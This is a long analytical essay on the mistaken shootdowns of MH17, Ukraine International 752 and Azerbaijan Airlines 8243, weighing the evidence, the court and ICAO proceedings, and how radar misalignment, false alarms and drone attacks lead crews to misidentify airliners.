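A TELAR from Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk, crossed the border that night with a crew. Photographs and videos show it on a flatbed trailer in Donetsk and several towns to the east, then driving south from Snizhne under its own power. By the afternoon it was in a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi. The European Court treated it as a launcher operating without the search radar or the rest of the system.

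Ukraine had closed the airspace below about 32,000 feet, but airliners were still crossing the area above that height. This kept them well out of reach of the shoulder-launched missiles that the separatists were known to have, which reached roughly 20,000 feet, but a Buk could reach almost 80,000. Ukrainian military aircraft had started flying higher to escape the smaller missiles, which made the separatists want a Buk. It also made a Buk more dangerous to use, because the military aircraft were now closer to the height of the airliners.

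### The launch

Two witnesses at the scene described the launch. One, known in the case as X48, was at a separatist checkpoint when he saw a dark green Buk drive past. Five or six minutes later he heard an explosion, and then saw a missile trail above his head. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021), MH17 was then about 34 kilometres to the north-west, at an altitude of around 10 kilometres. The missile took about 32 seconds to reach it and exploded beside the cockpit at 16:20 local time.

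If X48 remembered the interval correctly, and the crew still had to set up the launcher after he saw it, they fired almost as soon as they could. That would have left them very little time to study the track. But this inference is weak because it relies on one man's estimate of a few minutes. The crew could also have heard about an approaching aircraft before they saw it on their own radar.

A Buk missile steers by the launcher's radar signal reflected off the target, so the crew had to keep the radar on MH17 until the missile reached it. In principle, they could probably have made the missile miss by turning the radar away during its 32-second flight. But they would have had to learn something new about the aircraft in that time, and they were unlikely to learn it from anything in the launcher.

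It seems unlikely that the crew fired to save themselves, as Captain Rogers and the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado believed they were doing. The men in the TELAR had been sent to shoot down Ukrainian aircraft on behalf of troops on the ground. A crew with that task has until the target leaves the missile's range to decide, and if they wait too long, they lose the chance to hit it. That could still be serious if the aircraft was about to bomb the troops, but a transport passing overhead at 10 kilometres would have been a less urgent target. The crew may have felt threatened, because MH17 was approaching from the north-west and a Buk launcher is a valuable target for an enemy air force, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

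### What the people near the launcher believed

The second witness, M58, a volunteer fighting for the separatists, saw the missile rise towards a large aircraft and then the aircraft fall. He told the examining magistrate that he and the others had been very happy, because everyone, including the commanders, was saying that they had hit a military transport. A local commander drove off cheerfully to see the wreckage. He came back about an hour later looking sombre, and told M58 that it was not a military aircraft and that children's toys were lying around.

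M58 gave inconsistent answers about times, distances and the aircraft's height. The defence submitted a report by a forensic psychologist who thought him unreliable, but the judges disagreed. They gave little weight to such details and trusted him on the events a person would be most likely to remember, such as the launch and the change from joy to horror. They had also confirmed parts of his story using non-public information.

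M58 is a good source for what the fighters at the crossroads believed after the missile hit, but a weaker one for what the crew believed before they fired, because he was not in the launcher and was repeating what others had told him. The talk of a military transport could have started with the crew, or with a commander who had assumed the target was one. Still, the joy would be very strange if the commanders had knowingly ordered an attack on an airliner.

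Other evidence also suggests a mistake. The Public Prosecution Service said that the separatists had congratulated each other on shooting down an enemy aircraft. Leonid Kharchenko, the commander who had escorted the launcher to the field, reported its successful use to his superior, Sergei Dubinskiy. The Independent described a post attributed to Girkin, made soon after MH17 disappeared, which claimed that the rebels had shot down an aircraft. The separatists took the launcher back to Russia overnight with one missile missing, but this is weak evidence of what the crew believed, because people would hide the weapon after a deliberate attack too.

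The separatists' motives are perhaps the best argument that the shootdown was a mistake. They had spent weeks asking for a weapon to use against Ukrainian military aircraft, and they had nothing to gain by killing 298 people aboard an airliner that had no part in the war.

None of the intercepted calls include the crew. The judges attributed one phone to a crew member. It was active in Ukraine only on 17 July, but it was not tapped and never contacted a tapped number. Calls intercepted from Kharchenko's own phone stop at 14:10, more than two hours before the launch.

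### The Dutch and European judgments

In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague gave its verdict on four men, none of whom was accused of firing the missile himself. It convicted Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko, in their absence, of murdering everyone on board and causing the aircraft to crash. It sentenced them to life imprisonment and ordered them to pay the victims' relatives more than 16 million euros. It acquitted the fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, because he had not contributed to the Buk's use and had no authority to stop it.

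The judges found that the crew had apparently believed their target was military, and called the launch an error. They also called it intentional, because the crew had meant to destroy the aircraft and kill whoever was in it. The error was no defence for the three men, who were not lawful soldiers and had no right to shoot down any aircraft. A prosecutor, Thijs Berger, had argued the same in court, The Moscow Times (2021) reported. The Public Prosecution Service also distinguished MH17 on this ground from cases in which regular forces had hit an airliner by mistake. The judges accepted that believing the target to be military made the men somewhat less culpable, but not enough to spare them a life sentence.

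The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court 17 November 2022 judgment* (2022) does not explain why the crew aimed at MH17. The court could convict without knowing how any mistake came about, so it had little need to find out.

In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case that the Netherlands had brought against Russia. All 17 judges held Russia responsible, FlightGlobal reported. They agreed that the crew had most likely mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft, but they took this finding from the Dutch judgment, so it is not independent evidence. They did not decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both.

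The European judges considered whether the mistake could excuse the attack. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilian from military targets and to do everything feasible to verify the target. Some lawyers think an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the first rule. The judges saw no need to settle that point, because nobody had shown that this mistake was reasonable. A crew using a TELAR on its own could not tell an airliner from a bomber, so they needed another way to check, and the court concluded that they had none.

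The court inferred this because Russia had refused to identify the crew or let investigators question the brigade's commander, and had offered no evidence of any check. Drawing the worst conclusion is a fair way to treat a government that is withholding the answer, but it is a less reliable way to establish what happened in the field. The crew might have made a telephone call that nobody recorded, or received a report from somebody watching the sky. Dutch prosecutors had suggested that Pulatov linked the separatists' aircraft spotters with the crew. The judges in The Hague thought this speculative at best. They noted that Pulatov had called the number attributed to the crew, and been called from it, shortly after he met the convoy, but that neither side had got through.

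The European Court also listed steps Russia could have taken before anyone fired. Russia could have closed its own airspace near the border, told Ukraine that a Buk was there, or warned airlines. It could also have involved civil or military air traffic controllers, who know where airliners are and could have told the crew whether one was within range. The judges called these steps the very minimum and found that Russia had taken none of them. Russia was denying any part in the war, so secrecy stood in the way of a public warning. Secrecy was much less of an obstacle to privately asking Russian controllers what was about to enter their airspace, and their answer would have given the crew the information it lacked.

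### Russia's denials

Russia has always denied supplying the launcher or firing the missile. The dispute is now over who fired it and from where, not what type of weapon it was. Doctors recovered a bow-tie-shaped piece of steel from the captain's body, and the Buk's manufacturer, the Russian state company Almaz-Antey, agrees that only one kind of Buk warhead contains such pieces.

Almaz-Antey calculated that the missile had come from near another village, Zaroshchenske. The judges in The Hague rejected this because the company would not explain its methods well enough for Dutch and Belgian experts to reproduce the result. Several independent kinds of evidence pointed to the field near Pervomaiskyi. Photographs of the smoke trail, taken from two towns, gave lines of sight that crossed just west of the village. Satellite images taken after 17 July showed a scorched corner of the field and tracks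 as wide as a TELAR's.

Pulatov's lawyers suggested a different mistake, in which a Ukrainian crew had aimed at an Air India aircraft coming from the east and hit MH17 instead. The judges replied that the Air India flight was far out of range at the time. The launcher's radar would also have been pointing east, away from MH17, so the missile could not have picked up an echo from that aircraft.

Russia's evidence has proved unreliable. Four days after the crash, its defence ministry presented satellite photographs of Ukrainian Buks and radar images that supposedly showed a Ukrainian jet near the airliner. European Space Agency images and a Dutch study of the weather showed that the photographs could not have been taken on the days Russia claimed. Russia first told Dutch investigators that it had not kept the radar images, then found them two years later. A Russian specialist concluded that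 the supposed jet was falling wreckage from MH17. Russia also supplied statements from two people who said they had seen a Ukrainian launch, but the statements matched word for word even though officials had taken them separately.

The accusation that the calls and videos were forged is more serious, because Ukraine, a party to the war, had supplied many of the recordings. Investigators compared Ukraine's telephone data with records from other countries and with their own measurements of the network, and asked some of the speakers to confirm that the recordings were genuine. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much varied material so quickly without leaving a trace. The European Court concluded that Russia's inquiries were meant to deflect blame, and that the information they released was often inaccurate and sometimes invented.

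### What remains unknown

The Joint Investigation Team suspended its work in February 2023 after following every lead it could without Russian help. It had the names of 193 soldiers whom the brigade had sent to the border region by mid-July 2014, and judged that 35 of the officers it examined could have operated a TELAR. It had only second-hand information naming three possible participants. The team said that without the crew it could not establish why they had fired, who had given them orders or what the orders were. It is also unclear how long the crew watched the radar track, what label it carried and whether they knew that airliners were passing overhead.

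These gaps make it very hard to say what kind of mistake this was. The crew may have taken the word "foe" as evidence of a military aircraft. That would resemble automation bias, except that the machine had not malfunctioned and the crew had read too much into its label. Or somebody may have told them to expect a Ukrainian transport, and an aircraft of about the right size and height then appeared where they were looking. That would be scenario fulfilment, and the machine would have contributed little to the mistake. Or they may have known about the airliners and fired without caring to check. The European Court used the phrase "cavalier attitude" to describe the Russian state, but it would also fit such a crew, and a better display or more time might not have stopped them.

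Haste is an equally uncertain explanation. X48's five or six minutes suggest a hurried launch, but not why the crew hurried, and they could have let the aircraft go at less risk to themselves than Rogers believed he would face by doing the same. Anyone who cites MH17 to show that frightened people misread their instruments, or that people trust machines too much, is guessing at what happened inside the vehicle. It is better established that whoever was at the controls could not have told an airliner from a military transport by IFF, and that a computer with only the same radar would have had the same difficulty.

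### The case at ICAO

In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to ICAO's council for breaking Article 3 bis, the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. Russia pulled out of the proceedings in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17*. In May 2025 the council found that Russia had breached the article. The French Foreign Ministry noted that the council had never gone so far in such a case. The American Society of International Law dates the decision itself to 30 June.

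Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It challenged the council's jurisdiction, legal interpretation, factual findings and procedure (AP, 2025). Russia's foreign ministry said the ruling relied on "fabricated evidence" from Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025).

The other proceedings have produced little beyond judgments. Nobody appealed against the Dutch convictions, but Russia refuses to extradite its citizens. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025), the court had not yet decided in July 2025 what Russia owed the Netherlands, and more than 500 relatives had their own applications pending. Russia had told the court in 2022 that it would not pay. ICAO's council was also considering reparations when Russia appealed.

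Russia argues in the appeal that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. If the judges agree, the treaty's ban would not cover airliners flying over a war, where missile crews are most likely to be looking for targets.

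## Ukraine International 752, January 2020

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 crashed near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Three days later, Iran admitted that its forces had shot it down. Iranian investigators later published a second-by-second account of what the missile system's operator saw and did. Russia has never provided a comparable account for MH17. There is good reason for caution about the Iranian account, because officials had spent those three days denying that a missile had hit the aircraft, and only Iran has access to the launcher's recordings and crew.

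### A night on alert

On 3 January an American drone strike near Baghdad killed Major General Qassem Soleimani, a senior commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. At about 02:00 Tehran time on 8 January, Iran retaliated by firing about 22 ballistic missiles at two air bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops. Iranian commanders expected the Americans to strike back. They put their air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile units to temporary positions around Tehran, according to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a forensic analysis that also drew on classified intelligence.

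One of these units was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile system on a tracked vehicle. It has one radar to search for targets and another to follow them, and it steers its missiles by sending them instructions in flight. It has a range of 12 to 16 kilometres and can hit targets up to 6 kilometres high. Three or four people usually operate it, including a commander, a system operator and a driver. The unit reached Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, at around midnight.

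An attacker usually tries to destroy such launchers first, so the crew had reason to fear for their lives. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, later said that the air defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit. If he was right, the operator's own side had warned him of cruise missiles more than once. Those warnings must have been false alarms, because the Americans did not strike back. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, American commanders later revealed that they would have done so if the Iranian missiles had killed any Americans.

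Civil traffic was normal at Imam Khomeini International Airport that morning, with 21 flights landing and nine taking off safely before flight 752 left. Iran kept the airspace over Tehran open. Its one precaution for departing flights, from about 04:00, was to require military approval before pilots could start the engines. Flight 752's pilots asked to start theirs at 05:51 and had permission by 05:55. The plane took off at 06:12, delayed because staff had unloaded baggage to reduce its weight, and headed north-west on its usual route.

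### How southeast became southwest

A launcher's radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle. Converting that to a compass bearing requires the vehicle's heading, so the crew must align the system with north. The crew of this Tor got the alignment wrong after moving the vehicle, according to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020). From then on, the system added 107 degrees to every bearing.

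Compass bearings run clockwise from north, so east is 90 degrees, south is 180 and west is 270. When the operator detected Flight 752, it was southeast of the launcher, at 143 degrees, but the 107-degree error made it appear in the southwest, at 143 + 107 = 250 degrees. The error shifted the airliner's course in the same way. Its true course was 309 degrees, and 309 + 107 = 416, which is 56 degrees after subtracting a full circle of 360. An aircraft climbing northwest away from Tehran's airport therefore looked like one flying northeast towards the capital from the direction of Iraq.

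The error rotated the whole picture around the launcher without changing any distance, height or speed, or how directly the aircraft was heading towards the launcher. To fly straight at it from a bearing of 143 degrees, a pilot would have to steer 323, so flight 752 was pointing about 14 degrees to one side, both in reality and on the screen. The operator correctly saw that something was coming roughly his way but was mistaken about where it had come from.

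The Iranian investigators' July 2020 report gives the false course as 52 degrees in the text but 56 on the map. Only 56 fits the report's other figures, so 52 is probably a slip. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed the mismatch but took 52 degrees to be the direction the aircraft seemed to be coming from. In fact, 52 degrees is to the north-east, where the aircraft seemed to be going. World of Aviation correctly described the 56 degrees as an apparent heading.

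Iran's final report, published in March 2021, put the misalignment at 105 degrees instead of 107. The Canadian team did not measure it and used 105 because it was Iran's latest figure. With 105 degrees, the airliner would have appeared at 248 degrees on a course of 54, which makes no practical difference.

When the error began matters much more. According to the final report, the crew moved the vehicle about 100 metres at 04:54 for tactical reasons and lost the alignment then. Experts who advised the Government of Canada thought a misalignment of this size was conceivable but doubted this explanation. A Tor would probably drive such a short distance under its own power, which does not normally require realignment. A crew may have to realign the system after shutting it down to carry it on a trailer. That would fit the arrival at midnight better, but the experts could not confirm that it had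 happened.

If the error began at midnight, the operator could have seen all nine earlier departures in the wrong place. If it began at 04:54, he could have seen the four that took off between 05:00 and 05:39. Iran says the unit was on standby from the move until 06:07, which would make flight 752 the first departure to appear on the misaligned screen. The Canadian team did not believe that commanders expecting an attack would leave a launcher idle for more than an hour, and concluded that the unit had probably been operating all along.

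If the team is right, the misalignment alone cannot explain the shootdown, because the same unit had let at least four similar flights pass. Iran's version avoids this problem. It also suits Iran, because it leaves no earlier occasion on which somebody should have noticed the error.

### Forty-five seconds

The Canadian team took the detection time from Iran's July 2020 report and most of the later times from Iran's final report, in which the investigators had moved events two or three seconds earlier.

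| Event | Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran | Government of Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Operator detects the aircraft | 06:13:56 | 06:13:56 |
| Operator tries to report it to command | 06:14:21 | 06:14:19 |
| First launch | 06:14:41 | 06:14:39 |
| First warhead explodes | 06:14:59 | 06:14:56 |
| Second launch | 06:15:11 | 06:15:09 |
| Launcher's last contact with the second missile | 06:15:24 | 06:15:22 |
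| Fire breaks out on the aircraft | 06:16:11 | 06:16:11 |
| Aircraft hits the ground | 06:18:23 | 06:18:23 |

The Canadian times put 43 seconds between detection and the first launch, but that figure combines readings from two clocks. The July times, which all come from one clock, give 45 seconds, and the Iranian investigators allowed an error of three seconds in each. Hajizadeh told reporters that the operator had "10 seconds" to decide, but on either set of times he had more than four times as long. Hajizadeh may have been counting only from when the operator gave up on reaching his superiors, but even that call came 20 seconds before the launch.

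The operator could probably have waited longer still. When he fired again 30 seconds later, the second missile took only about 13 seconds to get close to the aircraft's path, so the target was still within reach. A real cruise missile might have been faster and left him less time, but the misalignment did not affect speed, so the track on his screen was moving at the speed of a climbing airliner.

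He also had about 17 seconds to change his mind after the first launch. Missile experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have prevented a hit by cutting off a missile's radar guidance at any point before it reached the aircraft.

The first explosion disabled the aircraft's transponder but did not kill the pilots. The cockpit voice recorder ran for another 19 seconds, and the Iranian investigators reported that the crew immediately began dealing with the emergency. The operator saw that the target was still flying and fired a second missile. Many air defence forces instead launch two missiles in quick succession and then check the result. The airliner turned right, apparently to return to the airport, and crashed more than three minutes after the first missile hit.

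### The call that nobody received

Iranian procedure required the operator to contact a coordination centre, which would check the target and give or refuse permission to fire. The Iranian investigators wrote that the operator had described the target over the communications network, but that the message had not got through and was not in the centre's recordings. The Government of Canada could not confirm that he had tried to send it.

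Hajizadeh said the network might have been overloaded or jammed. Iran's civil aviation authority, Tehran military prosecutor Gholam Abbas Torki and the Canadian team found no evidence of jamming. The Canadian team thought an overload more likely. Either the network could not carry the traffic of a night on high alert, or the people at the other end were too busy to deal with it. But an overloaded network should have cut off other launchers too, and Iran has not reported that it did. Iran also has not explained why the crew had no other way to reach their superiors.

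Binnie suggested that if the operator's message had reached the coordination centre, the centre might have realised the launcher was misaligned, because it had cleared the same flight to leave. This assumes that the office that cleared the flight was also the one meant to receive the message. Iran has never explained where the operator's coordination centre stood in the chain of command.

The outcome would also have depended on how the centre checked the report. The operator would have described a target to the southwest. An officer who checked the list of approved flights would have found no airliner there, and might have told the operator that the target was hostile. Checking another radar instead would have exposed the mistake, because it would have shown an empty sky to the southwest and an airliner at the same distance to the southeast.

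Under the rules the Iranian investigators described, an operator who couldn't reach the centre was not allowed to fire. This was stricter than the American rules of 1988, which let a captain fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The Canadian team thought commanders had probably delegated the authority to fire to a lower level than usual that night, but thought it very unlikely that they had given it to the operator himself. It found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he had fired without permission.

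### What the operator could have checked

An attacking cruise missile does not climb steadily like an airliner that has just taken off, and the misalignment did not hide the climb. But nobody outside Iran knows how precisely this Tor displayed changes in altitude. Radar screens of this type usually show every unidentified object with the same symbol. The strength of the echo might have suggested something much larger than a missile, but the Government of Canada could not establish whether the operator had easy access to that information.

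The airliner's transponder was working, and air traffic controllers were receiving its signals. Russian IFF equipment may be unable to interrogate a civil transponder, as with the Buk launcher in Ukraine, and the Canadian team could not find out whether this Tor vehicle had working IFF. Tor vehicles can also carry a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights although it was still dark, unless other lights near the horizon obscured them.

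Some air forces with older missile systems draw the civil air lanes on their radar screens by hand. That could have made things worse in this case, because the picture was turned by 107 degrees and an airliner exactly in its lane would have appeared far outside it.

The experts advising the Canadian team suggested another way the misalignment could have misled the operator. Commanders often give each launcher a sector to watch. If his seemed to face Iraq but actually faced elsewhere, ordinary departures could have appeared where he expected cruise missiles. He might then have focused on the aircraft's direction and ignored its climb. This would be close to scenario fulfilment on the Vincennes, except that the Vincennes crew had correct readings, while the Tor's screen showed the aircraft coming from the wrong side.

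The system gave a false direction because someone had aligned it wrongly, and a computer using the same alignment would have started with the same error. Iran has not published the heights and speeds shown on the operator's screen, or explained why he decided that the target was a cruise missile. Without this information, we cannot tell whether he misread good evidence or had very little of it.

### The Iranian and Canadian reports

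The Iranian investigators described a chain of four errors. The crew misaligned the launcher, the message to command failed, the operator mistook the airliner for a threat, and he fired without permission. In July 2020 they wrote that the aircraft would have survived if any one of these had not happened.

That is clearly true of the decision to fire without permission. But describing the events as a chain makes the safeguards look more independent than they were. The misalignment weakened two of the protections that were supposed to catch it, because it made the airliner look more threatening and would also have put a false position into any message the operator sent.

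Iran International noted that the 285-page final report did not mention the Revolutionary Guards. The investigators treated the military's conduct, apart from the operator's, as outside their scope. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called the report a cynical attempt to hide the truth. The omission of the military's wider conduct is hard to reconcile with what investigators at the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran had argued eight months earlier, that removing the people at fault would not prevent another accident if the conditions behind their errors remained.

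The Government of Canada agreed that the operator had probably misidentified the airliner, but it placed most of the responsibility on those above him. Iranian planners had rated the danger of misidentifying a flight as low for departures from Tehran but very high near the Iraqi border, where there would be less time to move airliners out of the way. The Canadian team found little basis for such a sharp distinction. Nobody in Iran could know where or when the Americans would strike, and commanders had put launchers on high alert under the flight path of a major airport.

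The only precaution for departures, military approval, also seems to have failed to inform the launcher crew. Iran says a joint civil and military office received the flight's details and the civil radar picture, but it has given no evidence that anyone passed them on to the launcher. If nobody did, the military's approval of flight 752 could not have helped the operator recognise the aircraft.

The team also criticised the operator's immediate superiors for not noticing that a launcher was reporting targets in the wrong direction. This part of its case is less certain. The team reasoned that if the operator had followed the official procedure for earlier departures, he must have spoken to his superiors about them, and they must have missed the error each time. That is plausible, but the team cited no recording of these conversations, and no such conversation would have taken place if the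 unit really was on standby.

Iran disclosed nothing about the operator's training or about what the others in the vehicle were doing. The team obtained unconfirmed information that he may have been an instructor on the Tor. If so, the usual remedy of more training would be less convincing, since he would already have known the system better than most of its users.

Canada was not a neutral investigator, because it had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents and was seeking reparations from Iran. Its team also used classified material that readers cannot check, but its criticism of the planning depends little on that material. Iran itself acknowledged the alert, the new launcher positions and the reliance on military approval for departures, and these were dangerous even if Iran's account of the operator is correct in every detail.

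### Whether the attack was intentional

Many of the victims' relatives do not accept that the shootdown was a mistake. Several families sued Iran in Canada, and in May 2021 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism under Canadian law. The court later awarded the plaintiffs 107 million Canadian dollars, according to the *Chronology of Justice* kept by the families' association, PS752 Justice. Iran took no part in the case, so the ruling was a default judgment and nobody had challenged the plaintiffs' evidence.

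Iran's behaviour after the crash gave the families good reason to be suspicious. The Government of Canada thought senior Guards officers had almost certainly known the cause at once, while civilian officials were blaming an engine fire. Workers began clearing the crash site with bulldozers within hours. The Canadian broadcaster CBC News later reported on a recording of a man its sources identified as Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif. The man suggested the shootdown was accidental, but also spoke of a "thousand possibilities", including a deliberate attack by infiltrators.

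The Canadian team looked for evidence of a planned attack and found none. It considered the remarks in the recording hypothetical. It also investigated a rumour that passengers had been taken off the flight beforehand, and found only two people who had booked but not boarded, both for ordinary reasons. When a pilot approaching the airport told the control tower that he had seen missiles, the controller sounded surprised and then tried frantically to reach flight 752. The controller's reaction is good evidence that the civilian controllers had no warning, though it doesn't show what the military knew.

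The team concluded that the operator fired deliberately but probably did not know his target was an airliner. The second missile is equally consistent with this conclusion and with a knowing attack on an airliner, because an operator who believes a cruise missile is coming will fire again if it keeps flying. The Iranian state also had no obvious reason to destroy this aircraft, as Iran's civil registry listed 152 of the people on board as Iranian.

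Iran's denials and its bulldozing of the crash site are weaker evidence of intent than they look, since officials may hide a humiliating mistake as readily as a crime. The secrecy also makes the Canadian finding less conclusive, because a team with no access to the crew or the launcher could rule out a large conspiracy more easily than it could rule out a single operator who knew he was firing at an airliner. A mistake is still the better explanation, because the false alarms, the misalignment and the alert account for the launch without anyone intending to destroy an airliner.

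### The Iranian trial and the international cases

Iranian military prosecutors indicted ten people without publishing their names or the evidence against them. In April 2023 a military court convicted several lower-ranking personnel. PS752 Justice records that the families' association and the governments seeking reparations called the trial a sham because it was neither independent nor open and held no senior official to account. The association had already asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in September 2022 to examine the case, but the prosecutor has not announced an investigation.

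Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought two cases against Iran. They filed one at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in July 2023 under the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty that requires states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aircraft. They argue that Iran did not do enough to prevent the shootdown and did not investigate or prosecute it fairly. The ICJ's *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025) records that Iran objected to the court's jurisdiction in January 2025. That suspended the main proceedings, and the four states replied in May 2025.

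In January 2024 the same governments complained to ICAO's council that Iran had broken Article 3 bis, the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. Iran does not deny firing the missiles, but calls the shootdown a human error and says it broke neither treaty. Its first defence was procedural, as its *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* sets out. Iran argued that the four states had never seriously negotiated, because they had insisted that it first admit liability. It also argued that the United Kingdom had not proved that any British nationals were on board. The Iranian investigators' figures include three passengers who had booked with British travel documents, though none had shown them at the border.

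The council rejected both objections on 17 March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Brazil dissented, saying that a demand for an admission of responsibility did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation. Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later, complaining that the council had held a single vote on two objections and later changed part of its reasoning. The four states answered on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). The ICAO case is on hold until the judges decide the appeal.

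Neither case has therefore addressed whether a government breaks the law when its crew shoots down an airliner it sincerely mistook for a missile. Iran argued the other side in the case it brought over Iran Air 655, which ended without resolving the question.

The families have had more success in changing how states investigate such crashes. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft comes down leads the inquiry, even if its own forces shot the aircraft down. The association campaigned for six years, with Canada's support, before ICAO's council adopted an amendment meant to reduce such conflicts of interest. It takes effect on 23 November 2028.

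## Misidentification during drone and missile attacks, 2024 to 2026

The operator who shot down flight 752 in 2020 was expecting an attack that did not happen. In the cases since December 2024, crews had real attacking drones and missiles on their screens, sometimes hundreds in a day, with airliners or friendly jets flying among them.

### What drones do to the evidence

*Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. By comparison, Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 engaged nine missiles in a month.

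Numbers like these change the base rate. A large share of alarms will be false when friendly flights far outnumber missiles, as they did in 2003, but in a heavy drone attack most alarms are true. Suppose 209 drones and 400 airliners cross a crew's screen in one day, and the crew mistakes one airliner in 100 for a drone. If it also spots every drone, it will have 213 alarms, and only four will be false. The crew has good reason to trust its alarms, but it still misidentifies four airliners, as many as it would on a day without drones. Those airliners may be in more danger during the attack, because on a quiet day an alarm would be unusual enough for somebody to check it.

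Drones also make some of the clues that distinguish an airliner from a threat less useful. Radars normally filter out slow objects and weak echoes so that birds and road traffic don't fill the screen. A crew looking for small drones has to relax those filters and accept more clutter. Attack drones of the Iranian Shahed type cruise at about 100 knots. An airliner cruises more than four times as fast but slows to about 140 knots on final approach. Speed is therefore least helpful near an airport, where airliners are also low. An airliner should still produce a much stronger echo than a drone, but the crew can use this only if their display shows the difference.

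A single slow drone can give a crew more time than a jet would. A drone flying at 100 knots takes 22 minutes to cover 37 miles, while an aircraft at 360 knots takes about six, although a low-flying drone may stay below the radar's horizon for part of that distance. The crew's task becomes difficult when many drones arrive at once, perhaps with much faster cruise missiles among them, and when the crew has to keep firing for hours.

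Defenders often jam satellite navigation because many drones steer by it, but airliners use the same signals. A pilot who loses them may stray from the route or need another attempt to land, and the position the aircraft automatically broadcasts may become wrong or disappear. Jamming and heavy radio traffic can also cut a launcher crew off from the people who know which flights are due.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

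On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 left Baku, Azerbaijan, for Grozny in southern Russia, with 62 passengers and five crew. Meduza's *Putin admits Russian air defenses downed Azerbaijan Airlines flight last year* (2025) reports that Ukrainian drones were attacking the region at the time. Azerbaijan's transport ministry said that the aircraft lost its GPS signal in Russian airspace, including over Grozny airport. Orda.kz's *Azerbaijan's Digital Development and Transport Ministry Comments on Crashed Embraer 190 Investigation* records that the weather was too poor for a second approach and the captain decided to return to Baku. The same weather would have made the aircraft hard to recognise by eye from the ground.

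Novaya Gazeta Europe, citing Kazakhstan's preliminary findings, reported that two blows struck the aircraft in quick succession at 05:13Z. The newspaper wrote that the aircraft was about to land, but according to the Azerbaijani ministry, the captain was already turning for home. The difference matters because the track of an aircraft descending slowly towards an airport looks more like an attacking drone's than the track of one climbing away.

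The pilots first told controllers that they had hit birds and that an oxygen cylinder had exploded in the cabin. They too had little evidence to explain a sudden event, and they chose causes more familiar to an airline crew than a missile. They then reported losing control. The damage had drained the hydraulic system, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Missiles Exploded Near Azerbaijani Plane That Crashed Last Year, Putin Admits* (2025). The pilots still crossed the Caspian Sea to Aktau in Kazakhstan, where the aircraft crashed at 06:27Z, 74 minutes after the strikes. Thirty-eight people died and 29 survived.

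Kazakhstan led the investigation because the aircraft came down there. Its investigators had the wreckage and, unlike the Iranian investigators of flight 752, did not work for the state suspected of firing. But they had no control over the launcher or its crew, which were in Russia.

Kazakhstan's 53-page preliminary report of February 2025 attributed the damage to the AZAL airliner to "external objects" and included photographs of a fuselage full of holes. Kazakhstan's transport ministry said the damage was typical of missile strikes. An Azerbaijani government source told Reuters that international experts had found a fragment of a Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range air defence missile, in the debris. Azerbaijan said there was no evidence of a bird strike or an exploding cylinder (Kun.uz, *Azerbaijan responds to Kazakhstan’s report on the AZAL plane crash*, 2025).

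In an interim report that December, the investigators wrote that "warhead elements" had presumably caused the damage, but they could not establish where the warhead had come from. They also found no traces of explosives from on board, which OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash* treats as further evidence against an explosion inside the aircraft.

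### Mistaken for a drone, or hit by a missile fired at one

A Russian missile could have damaged flight 8243 in two ways. A crew might have mistaken the airliner for a drone and fired at it, or might have fired at a correctly identified drone and damaged the airliner instead. Better identification would prevent the first kind of accident. Preventing the second would require crews to hold fire when an airliner was nearby, or commanders to keep airliners away. The second kind happened in 2001, when a missile meant for a practice drone destroyed Siberia Airlines 1812.

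Russian officials at first suggested bad visibility or birds, and later said that air defences had been firing at Ukrainian drones in the area. On 9 October 2025 President Putin told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that Russian forces had been tracking three Ukrainian drones that day, and he also blamed "technical failures" in the air defence system. He said that two missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, possibly because they self-destructed, and that their debris had probably done more damage than fragments from the warheads.

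Putin did not say what the missiles were aimed at, so they may not have been aimed at a drone. He argued that the aircraft would have crashed immediately if they had hit it directly. They could still have been aimed at it, because air defence missiles usually carry a fuse that sets off the warhead close to the target. The missile that destroyed MH17 also exploded beside the aircraft.

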